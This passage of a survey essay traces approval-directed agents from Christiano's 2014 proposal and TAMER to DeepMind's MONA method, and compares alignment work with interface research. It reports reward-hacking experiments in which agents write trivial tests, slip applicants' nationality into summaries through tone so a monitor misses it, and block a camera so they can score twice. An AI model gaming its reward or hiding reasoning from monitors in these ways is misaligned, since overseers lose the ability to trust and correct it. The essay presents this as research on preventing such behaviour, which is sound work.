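The comparison suggests that a mind can work this way, but people with such pride sometimes deceive those they admire. Byrnes also raises two problems without claiming to know how to solve them. First, a person considers several plans per second, or millions per year, so no human could inspect all of an AI's plans. The AI would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may differ from the real person. Second, the overseer may lack the knowledge to judge a plan. If an AI were inventing new nanotechnology, today's overseer might not understand its ideas, and a faithful imitation of the overseer would understand them no better.

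### The same rule as TAMER

Six years before Christiano's essay, Knox and Stone had built an agent that chose the actions it predicted would receive the most reward from a human trainer. This rule is nearly identical to Arthur's. Both agents rely on the person to consider later consequences. Because they don't add up future ratings, they have no incentive to walk back and forth to collect more praise.

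TAMER's trainer watches an action and presses a key within about a second, whereas Hugh's rating is usually hypothetical and represents his judgement after hours of thought, with whatever help he needs. The trainer's abilities also stay roughly the same, but Christiano wanted the overseer to improve along with the agent. Knox and Stone wanted agents to learn without many expensive trials in areas such as driving and financial investment, and they wanted people without programming expertise to be able to teach them. Christiano's aim was an agent with no reason to resist correction. Resistance to correction was hardly an issue for TAMER, because a program that plays Tetris has no means of deceiving its trainer.

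Unlike Christiano's essay, the earlier work includes experiments with people. These showed that an agent can learn quickly from a trainer's immediate judgements, at least in small tasks. The virtual-dog experiment, which came three years after the essay, showed that people's judgements of the same step can shift with the agent's past behaviour. If Hugh became stricter about every action by the same amount, Arthur's choice wouldn't change, because only the order of the ratings matters. But a learner like TAMER receives feedback on one action at a time, and may not be able to tell whether a lower rating reflects a worse action or a stricter trainer.

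The idea in *Approval directed agents* closely resembles TAMER, but no available evidence shows that it came from there. The essay names Bostrom and AIXI but does not mention Knox and Stone or any other research on agents trained by human reward. Christiano and his co-authors cited TAMER in their 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, so he knew of it by then, but the citation does not show that he knew of it in 2014.

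Another of Christiano's essays, *Efficient feedback*, comes even closer to TAMER's method. A user rates the answers a system proposes, and an evaluator learns to predict those ratings so that the user has to give fewer. The evaluator then trains the question-answering system while its own training continues. TAMER had no second system to train and used its predicted ratings directly. Christiano thought the idea was straightforward in principle but expected that making it work well would be challenging.

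### Act-based agents and the 2018 republication

Christiano came to see approval-directed agents as one kind of "act-based" agent, a name he credited to Yudkowsky. Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of, imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer. They all learn people's short-term, instrumental preferences and leave the long-term ones to the people.

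The boundary between narrow and broad preferences is blurry. Someone watching a chess program might prefer that it castle, that it keep its bishop, that it win the game, that its victory earn the research team respect, or that all this contribute to a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the last, and Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly where the important change happens. He also accepted that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. He saw human involvement as a temporary solution, perhaps lasting until society became ten or a hundred times more capable.

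These ideas became part of iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training more powerful systems. In each round, a fast agent learns from an overseer's judgements. Many copies of the agent then assist the overseer, and this stronger team trains the next agent. The judgements are the overseer's approval, as in approval-direction, and the growing team is a concrete version of the improving overseer.

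In November 2018, the Alignment Forum republished the 1 December 2014 essay as the first post in the second part of a series on iterated amplification. That part covered the intuitions behind the plan, and Christiano thought those intuitions might matter more than the plan. Shah's series on value learning was appearing at the same time.

Christiano and Shah both want an AI to serve people's present, limited aims and to change as those aims change. They reject the idea that designers must specify everything people value before the AI starts work, and they see a danger in agents that protect a goal of their own. Narrow value learning, the type Shah considers in *Human-AI Interaction*, is one of Christiano's three act-based approaches.

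But approval-direction does not by itself require continuing feedback. Arthur could in principle act on its predictions for years without Hugh ever answering a question. If Hugh's wishes changed in a way Arthur failed to predict, it would go on serving the old ones, which is the failure Shah wanted feedback to prevent. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to approve of Arthur consulting him. When much is at stake, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur ask the real Hugh even if it already knows the answer, so that it will also ask when it wrongly thinks it knows.

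## Training on approval of single steps

Christiano's 2014 essay described an agent that nobody had built. A group at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author, later trained language models on a closely related principle. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but an overseer rates that step by how useful it is likely to be later.

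MONA is meant to prevent one kind of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want). Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward, but they can't do this if they don't recognise the problem. When the Go program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, one of its moves baffled top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But if the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a baffling strategy might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

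MONA addresses only reward hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. It does not address single-step hacks, such as a flattering answer that a rater prefers to a true one.

### What each agent maximises

When choosing action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the two kinds of agent maximise

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad & r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]\\
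\text{MONA:}\quad & r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Both agents can learn to prepare for the future. The ordinary agent learns which preparations pay off by collecting the later rewards, while the MONA agent learns only the preparations that its overseer expects to be useful.

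Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 0.1, and a program that passes all of them earns 1. If the agent writes thorough tests, its program will pass 70 per cent of them and earn 0.7, but if it writes trivial ones, its program will pass them all. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they bring a total reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while thorough tests bring 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it counts only the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making its next step easier.

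Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and reward, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later one. The current reward includes the overseer's rating, so a MONA agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is, but not by doing something now that will corrupt its ratings later.

MONA's formal treatment and experiments are more original than its idea. The paper cites *Approval directed agents* as having a similar conceptual target. In *MONA*, a blog post about the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that non-myopic approval draws on Christiano's proposals. In the comments, one of the authors recalled getting the idea from Christiano or his blog posts, and from the researcher Jonathan Uesato, who had probably got it from Christiano. The paper also cites Knox and Stone's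 2012 work on ignoring future reward, which it calls complementary but not focused on reward hacking.

Chatbot training partly resembles MONA, since people usually rate one reply at a time and the chatbot learns to get higher ratings for each. MONA can also use rewards from the environment, such as whether a program runs, and can look a limited number of steps ahead. But human feedback does not by itself make training myopic, since the Atari agents of 2017 learned from human comparisons and still planned for the long term.

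### Trivial tests and slanted summaries

The first experiment used the two programming steps in the example above. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a problem in ordinary language, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Farquhar and colleagues ran the training ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same feedback for both.

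After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither had seen. MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training but didn't keep using them.

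In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A second model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality. Correct decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

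| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct loan decisions | nearly all | about 70% |
| Average penalty for mentioning nationality (maximum 1) | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | much lower reward | almost none |

The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned nationality, and a person would have trouble noticing the bias without seeing them side by side.

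A slanted summary might sway any reader, which would make this a single-step hack. To check, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy used them almost as well as the agent did. Later, the gap between them widened and the copy did worse, which suggests that the agent had learned to write clues that it could read better than the copy could. The gap alone would not show this, because the MONA agent developed a similar one just by getting better at loan decisions.

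An agent can learn to hide its reasoning even when it isn't penalised for stating it openly. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, perhaps because of its earlier safety training, and that this shaped what it learned.

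### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both. The second box earns as many points as 100 steps lose, and a game lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera always leads to a higher score if the agent delivers both boxes.

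The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary reinforcement learning, but learned to deliver one box under MONA. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the habit. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the trick, since this agent was already using it.

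The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often, but they could also solve the task with less accurate approval. Without any approval, an agent had to look several steps ahead to deliver a box. When the researchers made the trick harder, so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In a real task, however, designers would not know how many steps the shortest undetected trick takes.

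The approval in this game came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. This helps isolate the effect of myopic optimisation, but it gives the agent much better guidance than a human overseer could be expected to give on an unfamiliar problem.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they worked hard to make reward hacking easy to observe. In the programming task, for example, they told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it had too little room to improve. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can produce reward hacking, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

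The researchers left a further experiment out of the main results because it was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including coded opening bids, but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

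### Ratings that depend on results

MONA requires the overseer to rate an action by how good it seems, without checking what it eventually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of breaking this rule in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it soon began conveying nationality through tone again, because summaries that did so led the copy to make decisions with higher reward.

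This is a reason not to let the overseer use hindsight, which Christiano allowed in his essay. The danger is more practical than the one Oesterheld found, because an overseer using hindsight can reward a trick without noticing it.

Even a forecast can cause the problem if the forecaster knows more than the overseer. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well a summary will work. Traders who spot the coded nationality will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it works. The safest approach is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to judge how useful the action is, assuming the agent will carry on from there.

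The overseer can take some results into account. In the discussion of the blog post, a co-author considered an agent that books restaurant tables, and recommended showing the overseer the page that appears after each click. If an inattentive overseer approved a click on "Menu", they could see the mistake and approve going back. Showing the next page helps with such mistakes and seems safe, but rating the click by whether the agent eventually got a table would bring back the old incentive.

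### The price of short-sightedness

How well a MONA agent can perform depends on its overseer's foresight. Suppose the approval for an action equals the future reward the overseer would expect to earn if they took over afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the overseer's policy. Farquhar and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that this agent earns at least as much as the overseer would. The agent's policy is optimal if the overseer's policy is optimal.

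MONA can therefore produce an agent that is better than its overseer, because the overseer can recognise a better action than they would have chosen, just as an editor can recognise a better sentence than they would have written. But it would probably not have taught AlphaGo its famous move, since an expert rating the move at the time would have called it a mistake. Christiano's agent passed up the winning queen sacrifice for the same reason.

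A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. This is a loss if the reward measures what people want. If the reward is flawed, the agent may do better at the actual task, as it did in the programming experiment. The researchers intended MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate. For the systems of 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead.

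Monitoring becomes less reliable when developers also use it for training. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the loan experiment, Farquhar predicts that companies will find it politically hard to release agents that keep setting off their monitors, and will be tempted to train them until the alarms stop. An agent that benefits from the forbidden behaviour may then learn to hide it. MONA separates the reward for writing a summary for the monitor from the reward for the loan decision that follows, so the agent gains nothing from that decision when it writes the summary.

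MONA does not help with a trick that fits into one step. Some agents in the programming task wrote code that checked which test it was given and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs, but this kind of fix works only after someone has noticed the problem. For MONA to be useful, each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

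A myopically trained agent also might not act myopically. It might unintentionally take the first step of a trick because that step looks good for other reasons. It might also have acquired its own goals and choose an action that commits it to pursuing them later. Training would not reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might happen to reason that way. The researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar concern in 2020.

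### Learning the approval

In a real task, designers have no perfect policy from which to compute approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath tried replacing the exact approval in the camera game with a learned estimate. One classifier predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another how likely it was to lead to a blocked camera. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

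| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released. Heath confirmed that the data match the published claims but did not repeat the full training runs, so the figures are not an independent replication.

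The learned approval prevented cheating, but the agent failed at the task most of the time. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera first. With more training, it might learn the intended behaviour or start cheating, and these results give little reason to think either is more likely.

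Heath's classifiers also needed examples of blocked cameras labelled as cheating. MONA's main attraction is that it can work when the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as in the loan experiment. Using an overseer trained on labelled examples of the trick doesn't test this.

### Untested parts of the 2014 proposal

The experiments support Christiano's argument that rating actions can remove an agent's reason to pursue results its overseer would not endorse. But language models, not people, judged the tests and the loan summaries, and a computed policy supplied the approval in the camera game. The experiments therefore did not test Christiano's claim that people can judge actions well if they have enough time and help, or whether they could keep doing so as agents became more capable.

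The experiments did not test whether an agent that could resist being switched off, retrained or corrected would do so, although avoiding such resistance was a main reason for proposing approval-directed agents. They also did not test whether an agent would adapt if its overseer's wishes changed. After training, a MONA agent can keep acting without further ratings, so the method does not by itself provide the continuing feedback that Shah called for in 2019.

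More fundamentally, Christiano's Arthur is designed to act on predicted ratings, whereas MONA uses ratings to adjust a neural network, which may produce well-rated actions for some other reason. Christiano raised this doubt in 2014 about selecting agents only by their behaviour. The loan and programming agents behaved as intended in the researchers' tests, but both an approval-directed agent and an agent with some other aim would have done so.

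## Which lessons alignment writers used, restated or left aside

Farquhar and colleagues cited Christiano as well as Knox and Stone when they published their method of training on approval. Alignment researchers had not always credited earlier work so fully. Between 2014 and 2019, they drew openly on experiments with agents trained by human feedback but very little on interface research, even though researchers in that field had studied many of the same problems.

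### The citation record

*Approval directed agents* cites no research on learning from human feedback, even though one of its examples is a program that asks for more labels when it is uncertain. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano calls active learning a standard research problem in machine learning, and he expected work on feedback for AI safety to follow on from existing research. He clearly knew of the field, but he credits no particular study, so it is unclear whether any experiment with users influenced him.

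The origins of the assistance game are better documented. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues treat Fern's hidden-goal model as a special case of their own. They say the main difference is that the human in their model has a reason to teach. They also cite Maya Cakmak, who had studied how the robot Simon should ask questions, but they cite her for a paper on teaching, written with Manuel Lopes. In that paper, a teacher chooses the starting points for an expert's demonstrations to reduce the learner's uncertainty. The 2016 paper mentions neither TAMER nor any research on interfaces.

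In 2016, Taylor and three colleagues published a research agenda that called for systems able to notify people when the training data leave the right answer highly uncertain. LookOut had asked its users questions for a similar reason, but the precedent the agenda cited came from machine learning theory. It was a framework by Li, Littman and Walsh in which a program must either answer accurately or output "I don't know".

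By January 2017, at least one safety researcher was citing TAMER. In slides for a talk, Evans (2017) listed three ways to give a reinforcement-learning agent its goal. A programmer can write the reward function, the agent can learn from demonstrations, or a person can supply rewards while the agent acts, as in TAMER. Evans suggested reducing the burden on that person by letting the agent choose which actions to ask about.

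Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER and COACH later that year, along with a prosthesis controller that people trained by reward. But they took their basic approach from Riad Akrour and co-workers, who had asked people to compare whole runs of an agent's behaviour. By showing short clips instead, Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli in how they asked for comparisons. Fern and Tadepalli had also worked on the hidden-goal model, so they influenced both the assistance game and the preference experiments.

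Christiano and colleagues cite little interface research in their 2017 paper. Their references include Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures together, which its designers had presented at the main conference on human-computer interaction. They also include Knox and Stone's 2013 algorithm for far-sighted agents, from a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Christiano and colleagues mention both as examples of learning from people, but use no findings about users from either.

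Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gave a fuller list. They sorted earlier methods by what the person supplies: demonstrations, scores, recommended actions, values (as in TAMER), advantages (as in COACH) or preferences. For recommended actions, they cite a paper co-written by Charles Isbell, who helped build Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who studied Sophie's teachers. They also cite a book on active learning, but nothing by Horvitz, by Amershi, or by Fails and Olsen.

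In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues also classified TAMER and COACH as myopic methods. They suggested that myopic agents might be less prone to problems like disabling an off switch, since such behavior might benefit the agent only after several steps. With either method, a user could teach an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one, but would also be responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Knox and Stone had valued short-sightedness because it got their simulated frog to the water, while Leike and colleagues saw it as a possible safety measure. This is the clearest case of alignment researchers building on a result from interactive learning.

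### Shah on the human side of the interaction

Shah mentions almost none of this work in his essays. He explains why an AI system should seek feedback and be uncertain about its reward, then in a later essay turns to the human who gives the feedback. There he discusses how the system should interpret feedback and how people should decide what feedback to give.

Shah begins with a popular example in which an AI rewarded for making paperclips pursues them at the expense of everything else. He treats the reward function as feedback that the AI has misread. The AI behaves as if the function specified the best behaviour in every possible environment, but whoever wrote it cannot have considered them all.

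Inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and co-workers, makes a weaker assumption, which is that the reward function led to good behaviour where its designer tested it. Shah applies this to a boat-racing game. If the highest-scoring boat also won the race in training, "maximise the score" and "win the race" explain the designer's choice equally well. Suppose the boat then reaches a course where it can collect points endlessly by going in circles:

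| Action | Value if the designer wants points | Value if the designer wants to win | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle for points | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Race to the finish | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

A boat that maximised the average reward would go in circles. Under inverse reward design, the boat takes the action with the best worst case, so it races. Shah notes that a system in this position could also ask for more feedback. In the example, asking first would be worth 15 on average, minus the penalty for asking.

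Learning from demonstrations or comparisons also requires an assumption about how people choose. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options with higher probability, which treats every human bias as random noise. Critics of ambitious value learning argue that any such assumption will be wrong somewhere, so no system can recover a person's true utility function. Shah thought an imperfect assumption might still be enough to learn some values, at least as well as humans can.

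Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had tested how much a robot's assumption about human reliability matters. A simulated person steered a robot around a map to show it which places were rewarding, and the robot then had to find its own way. It did best when it assumed that the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing from the demonstration if it assumed that the person acted at random. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different reward functions predicted the same route, so the person could not show it which was correct.

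Leike and colleagues had pointed out a circularity in having a system learn what feedback means: it would have to learn this from feedback it cannot yet interpret. They proposed starting with well-established forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using these to teach the system other forms. A reader of Shah's essay suggested relying on what people do, because they are bad at explaining their reasons, and treating what they say as just one more source of evidence. Another participant agreed that a system can't take people's words literally, but said the hard question is how else it should interpret them.

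Shah suggests training overseers to give feedback in the way the system expects. AI researchers already go through something similar when they learn to write reward functions that produce the behaviour they want. Overseers using inverse reward design would need to learn to test their reward function thoroughly in the training environment, while those using inverse reinforcement learning would need to learn to demonstrate the task as well as they can.

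In an assistance game, the most helpful demonstration may be slightly worse than the person's best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes two office supplies, after which a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 in their own output but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

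Shah also wanted overseers to be more careful than they otherwise would be, thinking hard about consequences, avoiding risks and keeping their options open, so that the system would learn to do the same. He hoped overseers could relax once it had learned these concepts.

Some systems might not need an explicit assumption about feedback, because an AI that learns to imitate human reasoning may also learn how people interpret one another's speech. Shah includes iterated amplification in this group, along with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He still thinks judges would need training, because debate only works if they reward the system that gave the most true and useful information.

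Shah makes the comparison with human-computer interaction in a parenthesis. He finds it useful to see the problem as one of giving people better, easier-to-use tools for controlling AI. He says researchers had moved from direct programming to reward functions and were now trying comparisons, rankings and demonstrations. He names no experiment or researcher from human-computer interaction, and the rest of the essay doesn't depend on the comparison.

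Shah's main suggestion, to train the teachers, runs against the usual practice in interactive machine learning. When Sophie's teachers used rewards to hint at what the robot should do next, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could accept guidance. Training the teachers could be cheaper and more reliable for a small group of professional overseers, but it is a poor plan for millions of ordinary users, who will keep giving feedback in whatever way seems natural.

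### Six lessons

Alignment writers took up the main lessons of the earlier research to very different degrees:

| Lesson | Status in the alignment writings | Nearest equivalent there |
|---|---|---|
| People are not oracles | Partly cited | Evidence that people use numerical rewards badly; allowances for random mistakes |
| Feedback depends on what the learner is doing | Cited | Studies of people teaching robots and a virtual dog |
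| Teaching changes the teacher | Restated without citation | Concern that an overseer's values will shift |
| Questions have a cost | Restated without citing interface research | Agents that pay to observe a reward |
| Users need undo | Absent | Precautions against irreversible mistakes |
| Systems must be tested with real users | Absent as a principle | Experiments with paid contractors; a warning about wrong assumptions |

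Alignment writers discuss human error at length. Leike and colleagues cite Thomaz, Breazeal and the virtual-dog experiment as evidence that people generally do poorly when they train agents with numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues reported that contractors may have labelled inconsistently, and they measured how clip length affected the time contractors took. Contractors needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while the time they spent on longer clips grew roughly in proportion to length. The team therefore chose the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held. This was effectively an interface experiment, but they cite no interface research for it.

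Amershi and colleagues also said that people dislike answering one question after another. The alignment writings hardly mention boredom or irritation, perhaps because contractors or the researchers themselves answered the questions.

Alignment writers' use of earlier work is easiest to trace for the finding that feedback depends on the learner, because Leike and colleagues cite the experiments that established it. Christiano reached a related conclusion in *Efficient feedback* without citing any such experiments. He preferred comparisons to scores partly because people may want to become stricter as a system improves, and scores would then need constant adjustment. He seems to have had a deliberate change of standards in mind, whereas the people who trained the virtual dog changed theirs without being asked, which is harder for a designer to correct for.

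Christiano and Shah worried that an overseer's values might change, through long reflection or under the influence of an AI. Neither mentions the musicians who changed their goals while training the Wekinator. Leike and colleagues criticised the assistance game for assuming that people know their own reward function, since people who did could give it to the machine. The older studies could have offered a way to investigate how people's goals change on a small scale, by recording what people want before and after they train a system.

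Alignment researchers took up the cost of asking questions through work on reinforcement learning. A 2016 paper by Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier studied agents that observe rewards at a cost, and both the preference paper and the reward-modelling agenda cite it. The agenda adds that an agent should share responsibility for deciding when it needs feedback, because providing feedback at the right time could otherwise be prohibitively expensive. Horvitz had solved a version of this problem in 1999 for interruptions, whose cost varies from moment to moment, unlike a contractor's hourly wage.

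Another restatement came from an online discussion about alignment, where one participant contrasted active learning, in which the AI chooses the questions, with "interactive training", in which a human supervisor also monitors the AI, questions it and selects feedback intelligently. The participant wanted training to look more like teaching other humans. Crayons had worked in much this way, but the participant cited no work on interactive machine learning.

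The alignment writings concentrate on preventing mistakes, and none proposes an undo function for overseers. Leike and colleagues point out that researchers can restart a simulation, but a personal assistant should never write certain emails. They suggest having one part of an agent produce a readable plan, which the user can approve before another part carries it out. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for a while before the agent began learning from it, to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy.

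These precautions make sense when an action can do lasting harm, but much of training happens before a system acts in the world. An overseer who realises they answered carelessly for an hour could withdraw those answers and return to an earlier model. CueFlik's users made good use of this ability, and giving it to overseers would be easy enough to be worth trying.

Alignment researchers did not always test their methods with real users. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that experienced users would not behave as many learning systems assume. They cited an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in serious accidents, to show that wrong assumptions about users expose software bugs. Their own experiments, however, used a simulated human and 500 randomly generated reward functions. Christiano and colleagues tested their method with people and pointed out that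 Wilson's team had used only simulated feedback.

The 2018 agenda describes five ways to establish trust in an agent: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. The tests it describes use held-out data, simulated environments and attackers who try to make the agent misbehave. Leike and colleagues also recommend generating artificial feedback from hidden game scores. This makes algorithms easier to compare, but the CueFlik experiments had shown that a theoretically better choice of examples may not help real users.

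A missing citation is weak evidence that a researcher did not know a piece of work. Authors leave out papers they have read, and they pick up ideas in unrecorded conversations. We know that Shah drew on conversations with Hadfield-Menell only because he acknowledged it. Some of the lessons, such as that unwanted interruptions annoy people, are also ordinary enough to learn without reading a paper. Even a citation may show only that the authors knew of related work.

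### Whether the older findings carry over

Alignment researchers can reasonably defend leaving much of the interface research aside. The errors in a program like Crayons were obvious and harmless, but a system more capable than its overseers may make harmful errors that are hard to spot.

Continuing feedback lets people correct a reward model that an agent has begun to exploit. But *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that an agent that maximises its reward function while still learning it from a person may gain by manipulating that person. CueFlik had no incentive to mislead its users, so experiments with it cannot show how well people would resist a system that had one.

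This defence works much better against the encouraging results than the discouraging ones. The fact that five people trained a skin classifier in minutes is little reason to expect people to supervise an AI scientist successfully. But if people followed bad advice about spreadsheets from a well-meaning expert, they will probably do no better when the advice is more persuasive and they understand the subject less.

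Some of the discouraging results may depend on the setting. Simon's teachers felt bombarded by questions when nothing important was at stake, and a well-paid overseer with a serious job might tolerate far more. The evidence that people's judgments change with what they see on a screen seems more likely to apply in other settings, because it doesn't depend on mistakes having minor consequences or being easy to see.

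The methods still carry over. Researchers can ask people questions that are too hard for them but whose answers the researchers know, vary the help people receive, and measure how often they approve a wrong answer. Such an experiment can show whether a particular way of presenting evidence already fails against a system much weaker than an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, though it cannot reproduce such an AI.

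### Later contact between the fields

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needs social scientists, because many alignment methods rely on asking people questions and their success depends partly on how people reason and where their biases lie. They proposed experiments in which people would play every role. In a test of debate, for instance, two people would argue in front of a human judge. Researchers could then learn whether judges reward the truth before AI systems are able to debate well. Horvitz's group had used a similar method in the 1990s, when a hidden expert played the part of a help system.

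Researchers in human-computer interaction also took up alignment. In 2023, Michael Terry and colleagues analysed it as a problem of interface design, in which a user has to tell a system what to produce, influence how it does so, and check the result. In 2024, Hua Shen and colleagues reviewed several hundred papers and argued for "bidirectional" alignment, in which people also adapt to AI, though the term doesn't specify which adaptations people should welcome. The Wekinator's users had already adapted in this way, sometimes to their benefit.

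Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had worked on both the virtual-dog experiment and the framework that Taylor's agenda cited. In "The HCI of HAI", a seminar talk for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he compared ways of telling machines what to do, starting with direct programming and moving on to reward functions, demonstrations and rewards given by a person. This sequence closely resembles the one in Shah's aside, but there is no evidence that either man took it from the other.

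According to an attendee's account, Littman described difficulties at each stage. People without programming experience had trouble telling "if the dog goes outside while it is raining" from "if it starts raining while the dog is outside". In another study, most participants rewarded a virtual dog both for walking along a path and for reaching the door at the end, which gave the dog the same reason to avoid its goal that Knox and Stone's frog had.

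The attendee also notes that people sometimes want to state a rule. A car might learn to stop at red lights from crashes, demonstrations or punishments, but if its passengers punished it for running them, it might choose routes without traffic lights. Telling it to stop when the light is red is much simpler. The students who reviewed an email program's folder choices had wanted to give such instructions. Leike and colleagues also expected feedback in ordinary language to be much more efficient, though they did not cite the email study.

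The attendee objected that Littman's approach, like assistance games, assumes people have a fixed intention that they are trying to communicate. He described building a wind monitor for paragliders. High winds knocked over the first versions, so he made a stronger frame. Then he learned that paragliders wanted to know how much the wind varied, and finally he realised that he wanted a hobby rather than a company. An AI could not have uncovered this intention at the start because he had not yet formed it.

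He concluded that people and machines should together align themselves with something beyond the person's present intentions. A reader accepted that an AI should expect intentions to change, but doubted that this required anything "bigger" to align with. That doubt seems justified, because the example shows that a person can learn what they want by building things, and an AI could help with that without any theory of what lies beyond human intentions. The AI would still have to avoid steering the person towards whatever it could most easily provide.

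Bridgers and colleagues (2025) returned to the division of labour between people and machines in work on combining human and AI judgement. They expect that people will have to keep giving input because human values continue to evolve, which is also Shah's reason for wanting continuing feedback. They add that on questions of human values, people are more accurate than AI by definition. This is true only in the sense that nobody else can decide what a person values. People can still misreport their values, or give answers they would take back after seeing the consequences.

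One reader of their work asked for more translation between the jargon of AI and human-computer interaction, and pointed out that the phrase "active learning" never appeared. The omission mattered because anyone who combines human and AI judgement has to decide which cases to send to a person, and researchers on active learning had spent years studying that choice.
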